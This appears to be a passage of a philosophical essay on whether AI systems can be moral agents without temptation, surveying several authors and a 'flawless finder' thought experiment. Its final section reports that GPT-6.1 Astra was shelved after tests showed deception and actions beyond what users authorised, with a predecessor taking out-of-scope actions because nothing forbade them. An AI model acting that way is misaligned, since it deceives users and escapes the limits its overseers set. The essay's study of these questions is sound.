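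DeBaets also discusses a moral version of the Turing test, which Colin Allen and colleagues proposed. In the original test, an expert converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The moral version would assess ethical knowledge and decisions. But people often behave badly, so passing for human is a low standard. An examiner might also spot the machine because it behaved too well.

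She doesn't expect robots to be perfect. They might take a situation too literally, miss a lie that shows in someone's face, or keep reordering their priorities until it is too late to act. In her view, a moral agent needs a way of acting in the physical world, the ability to learn, empathy, and an aim towards the good, but it doesn't need to be tempted by anything bad.

Brożek and Janik (2019) argue in *Can artificial intelligences be moral agents?* that no human being could be the kind of agent that Kantian or utilitarian theory describes. A perfect utilitarian, for example, would care no more about his own toothache than about a stranger's. They find it ironic that a machine could come closer to such an ideal than a person could. But they also argue that actual moral practices depend on intuition and vary between cultures, and that a machine applying abstract rules would not fit into them.

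Brożek and Janik set two conditions for moral agency and conclude that existing machines met neither. The internal condition is connected with emotion, which does not drive what machines do. The external condition seems to be that other people recognise the agent as a moral agent. Brożek and Janik think that as machines become more like humans, they will be better able to take part in moral practices and people will be more likely to recognise them as moral agents.

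The external condition is the weaker of the two. The people of Huckleberry Finn's town did not recognise Jim as a full member of their moral community, but he was still a moral agent. The internal condition is more plausible, because a machine that feels no anger or greed may feel no pity either. But an agent can have emotions without being tempted. The flawless finder can worry about the wallet's owner and grieve when she loses her money, so it could meet the internal condition without struggling.

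### Following a rule without seeing the reason

Bojanowski considers an AI system that always does what Kant's moral law requires. Like a holy will, which needs no commands, it has no competing inclinations, but he thinks the resemblance is superficial. Even Kant's self-interested shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty, but Bojanowski denies that a system built from neural networks can do so. In his view, it responds to statistical patterns as Pavlov's dogs responded to their conditioning, and people, not the system, see its conduct as something everyone could do. He calls such systems "shmoral agents", which only imitate morality.

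He concludes that artificial agents have no dignity, so people may use them merely as means. He accepts that they have a kind of quasi-obligation, because they can solve problems and affect the world, but he thinks they have at best indirect rights.

His argument depends on understanding and consciousness. He thinks the machine can neither understand the moral law nor feel humiliated at breaking it. He also regards Kant's perfect beings as moral, though they are never tempted, so a lack of temptation can't be his reason for excluding the machine.

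He may be too quick to infer that a system has no understanding just because it works by statistical patterns. List (2025) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we can describe a person as a mass of firing neurons, but that doesn't make it wrong to say she voted for a party because she liked its policies. List also cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a language model might have beliefs because beliefs would help it predict text. This makes understanding possible in principle, but a system could accurately represent the distance between two cities without understanding why anyone should keep a promise.

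Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that AI systems are not Kantian moral agents but argues that engineers can still use Kant's test of universal law to constrain them. In the same way, parents teach a child to tell the truth before the child understands what is wrong with lying. To see what an existing system would do, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to judge, as a Kantian, a man called Harry who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini replied that Harry's principle failed the test, because resources would run out if everyone wasted them. When Sanwoolu asked what other principles Harry might have acted on, Gemini suggested that perhaps he couldn't afford a better oven, and called this case "trickier". The answer was sensible, but an attentive person might have considered Harry's reasons for using that oven before condemning him.

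### A robot that questions its rules

In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) starts from the idea that machine ethics should ultimately aim to build a praiseworthy agent. He argues that such a machine might decide to stop behaving morally.

Podschwadek's example is Maintenance Unit 14, a robot that needs to get through a doorway in a military facility. Frank, a large co-worker who is slightly drunk and in a bad mood, is blocking the doorway and refuses to move. Podschwadek argues that the robot deserves praise for leaving Frank alone only if it has beliefs at three levels.

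1. Using its built-in taser on Frank would clear the doorway.
2. It is wrong to taser a co-worker in these circumstances.
3. It is morally good to accept the second belief as a valid judgment on the first.

Podschwadek calls the third step *normative endorsement*. If the robot spared Frank only to avoid being dismantled, it would behave correctly but deserve no praise. If its makers had made it unable to question the rule, it would be good only in the sense that "a sharp knife is a good knife". But a robot that can endorse a rule can also stop endorsing it. Moral rules conflict and leave gaps, and a clever robot would probably notice this and might improve the rules, improvise, or give up on morality altogether. Manufacturers might therefore have to choose between making a robot safe and making it praiseworthy.

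Podschwadek's robot would fail because it had thought about its rules and found them inadequate, not through weakness of will, so his argument gives the agency claim less support than it may seem to. The argument depends mainly on reflection, and he takes no position on whether the robot would have to be conscious. He comes closest to requiring struggle when he says that praise is closely linked to weighing moral reasons against pressing reasons of other kinds, such as self-interest. But someone can see a selfish reason without feeling drawn to act on it, so such weighing need not be a struggle.

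Podschwadek is right that a praiseworthy agent must be able to question its rules, but it doesn't follow that the agent must be able to act badly. A robot could ask every morning whether the ban on tasering Frank was justified and always conclude that it was, just as a mathematician can keep checking a sound proof without finding a mistake. Rejecting a rule can also be an improvement. If the facility's rules allowed the robot to taser prisoners for walking slowly, a robot that refused would be less reliable to its employer but morally better. The practical worry remains that a manufacturer who lets a machine question its rules can't be sure it will keep the good ones.

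### An app for a dying father

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) compares three men who need help with a decision. Brian uses an app to calculate what a mortgage would cost. Charles follows an engineer's advice about a noise in his car. Adam has to decide how hard doctors should try to save his father, who is in a coma. With treatment, his father would probably live for another ten years in poorer health, but if he dies, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly.

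Brian and Charles seem sensible, but Adam seems shallow. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but Adam's decision is still his own even if he takes advice, and any remorse he later feels will be for what he did, whatever the app told him.

Sparrow also thinks the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father might help Adam with a remark that would be banal if printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such experience to speak from. It also lacks a face and body that would let people tell whether it meant what it said.

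Adam's case is good evidence that people shouldn't hand over such decisions, whether to an app or to a wise friend. It doesn't show that a machine could never face a moral decision of its own. Sparrow's argument for that claim relies on remorse. He thinks a moral decision can be a machine's own only if we can make sense of the idea that guilt might blight its life or forgiveness transform it, and he finds it hard to imagine such a machine. Since a machine's output can't prove that the machine has the inner state it reports, he thinks we could attribute remorse to a machine only if it had an expressive body and a place in people's daily lives.

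This argument depends on an agent having something like a human life, including its emotions, but not on the agent being tempted. The flawless finder lives among people and can be horrified to learn that it has helped harm someone. Sparrow also relies heavily on what observers can see, but a patient whose illness has paralysed her face and voice can feel remorse that nobody notices. He could reply that we already know what kind of life she has led. But then how she has lived matters more than how she looks or sounds, and a machine that had lived and worked with the same people for forty years might have that kind of life too. Sparrow suspects that by then it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

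### Moral agency without feeling

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disagrees with philosophers who think machines can't be moral agents because they are not conscious. By consciousness she means *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt quality of experience, such as how pain feels. She imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who want to build a robot that is a moral agent but have no way of making it conscious. She argues that the robot could still have the four capacities that moral agency requires.

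- **Action.** The robot could act on beliefs and desires. A woman who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard need not feel anything in particular, so wanting something doesn't always require a feeling.
- **Moral concepts.** The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad, without knowing what pain feels like.
- **Responding to moral reasons.** Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice the danger, count it against the short route, and be able to choose differently if the facts change. Semler thinks a being could do all this without feeling anything.
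- **Moral understanding.** The robot could follow an explanation of why an act was wrong, explain it in its own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that people need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like to understand why pain matters, even if they haven't felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that a little experience gives people little insight into other kinds of suffering. Someone who has sometimes been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression. Nobody can imagine how an octopus suffers, yet people can understand that it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler challenges her opponents to explain why a small amount of feeling should determine whether an agent understands morality.

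She admits that her argument is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She also does not expect to convince those who base moral responsibility on emotions.

Semler's robot is in a worse position than the flawless finder. The finder has never been tempted to steal, but it has other experiences to draw on when a thief describes his life, while the robot has no experiences at all. One can therefore reasonably think that an agent can understand theft without having been tempted, but doubt that an agent that has never felt anything can fully understand cruelty.

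Semler argues more convincingly that the robot could have obligations than that it could deserve praise. If it can recognise what people need and act on that, they can reasonably make demands of it. But deserving praise depends at least partly on caring about others. Semler says the robot could desire that other people be well off, and might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. It is hard to say whether a desire the robot does not feel would amount to caring.

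### Free will without moral responsibility

List asks whether AI systems can have free will, and argues that an agent has it if it meets three conditions. It must act on goals and beliefs, or on states that function in the same way. It must have different courses of action to choose from. Its goals and beliefs must also control what it does. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee explains why he raises his arm.

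List would decide whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better. A thermostat and a simple chess computer fail this test because simpler explanations work just as well. A much more complex system might pass, even if its software were deterministic. List thinks alternatives matter at the level of beliefs and goals, where a less detailed description can leave several options open even if an exact description of the hardware allows only one next step.

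List applies a similar thought to Martin Luther, who allegedly said he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced the criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. The flawless finder might likewise be able to keep the wallet but always reject that option because of its values. Someone could object that the finder's values, unlike Luther's, can't change. That makes the finder more constant than Luther, but it doesn't obviously show that the finder makes no choice.

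List holds that free will, as he defines it, doesn't require consciousness. Free will isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires moral agency, including the capacity for moral thought. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack that capacity. A machine might similarly have free will and be no more to blame for its choices than a chimpanzee. Libertarians such as Kane would also require an agent to have formed its own character through undetermined choices. List doesn't mention temptation in his conditions for either free will or responsibility.

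### A wanton or a flawless agent

The absence of inner conflict doesn't show that a machine is principled. Frankfurt's wanton also acts without struggling, because it doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Sanwoolu recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI system is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth and much of the universe into paperclips. The system is free of greed, anger and laziness, and nothing tempts it away from its work. It is much more like the unreflective finder than the flawless one, because it never considers whether paperclips are worth the destruction.

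Language models are harder to classify because they can produce criticisms of almost any goal, including one someone has just given them. Their classification depends on whether these criticisms affect what they do. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot tells it to keep any cash it finds. If the robot can explain perfectly why theft is wrong but keeps the cash anyway, it may only be reciting the explanation. If it returns the money even when nobody is checking, its judgment may be guiding its conduct.

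Even then, its makers might have trained it to return money without giving it any grasp of why it should. Its behaviour in cases unlike its training would be more informative, such as when a wallet contains two people's driving licences or when someone has thrown away banknotes on purpose. A machine that handled such cases well would begin to resemble the decent finder. To resemble the flawless finder, it would also have to be incapable of going wrong when its circumstances changed.

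### Conflicting tendencies in current systems

Current systems have serious flaws. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release, because in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, for example because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

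This looks like weakness of will, and there does seem to be a conflict behind it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, but worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope.

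Two conflicting tendencies in an artificial agent don't amount to temptation, because neither has to be a judgment about what is right. A system can classify an action as out of scope without treating that as a reason not to do it. If it goes ahead because nobody has explicitly forbidden the action, it is more like a driver who has persuaded himself that a parking sign doesn't apply to him than one who parks there knowing he shouldn't. Its written reasoning may also not reflect what produced its behaviour, in which case the reasoning is weak evidence of what the system judged.

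A system would give better evidence of temptation if it opposed one of its own tendencies, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. It might ask the user before a long task to withhold a tool it had misused, or it might report a lapse that nobody had noticed. Either would be more convincing if nobody had trained the system to do it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the problems and use further training that rewards correct behaviour. That may make later models safer by strengthening their tendency to stay within limits, but this tendency would still not be a judgment about what is right.

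Suppose engineers built a robot with a tendency to keep wallets it found and a slightly stronger tendency to return them, so that it hesitated for half a minute before handing each one over. It would be no more of a moral agent than a robot that returned them at once. If neither robot understood why the money mattered to its owner, or cared whether she got it back, the hesitation wouldn't make up for that.
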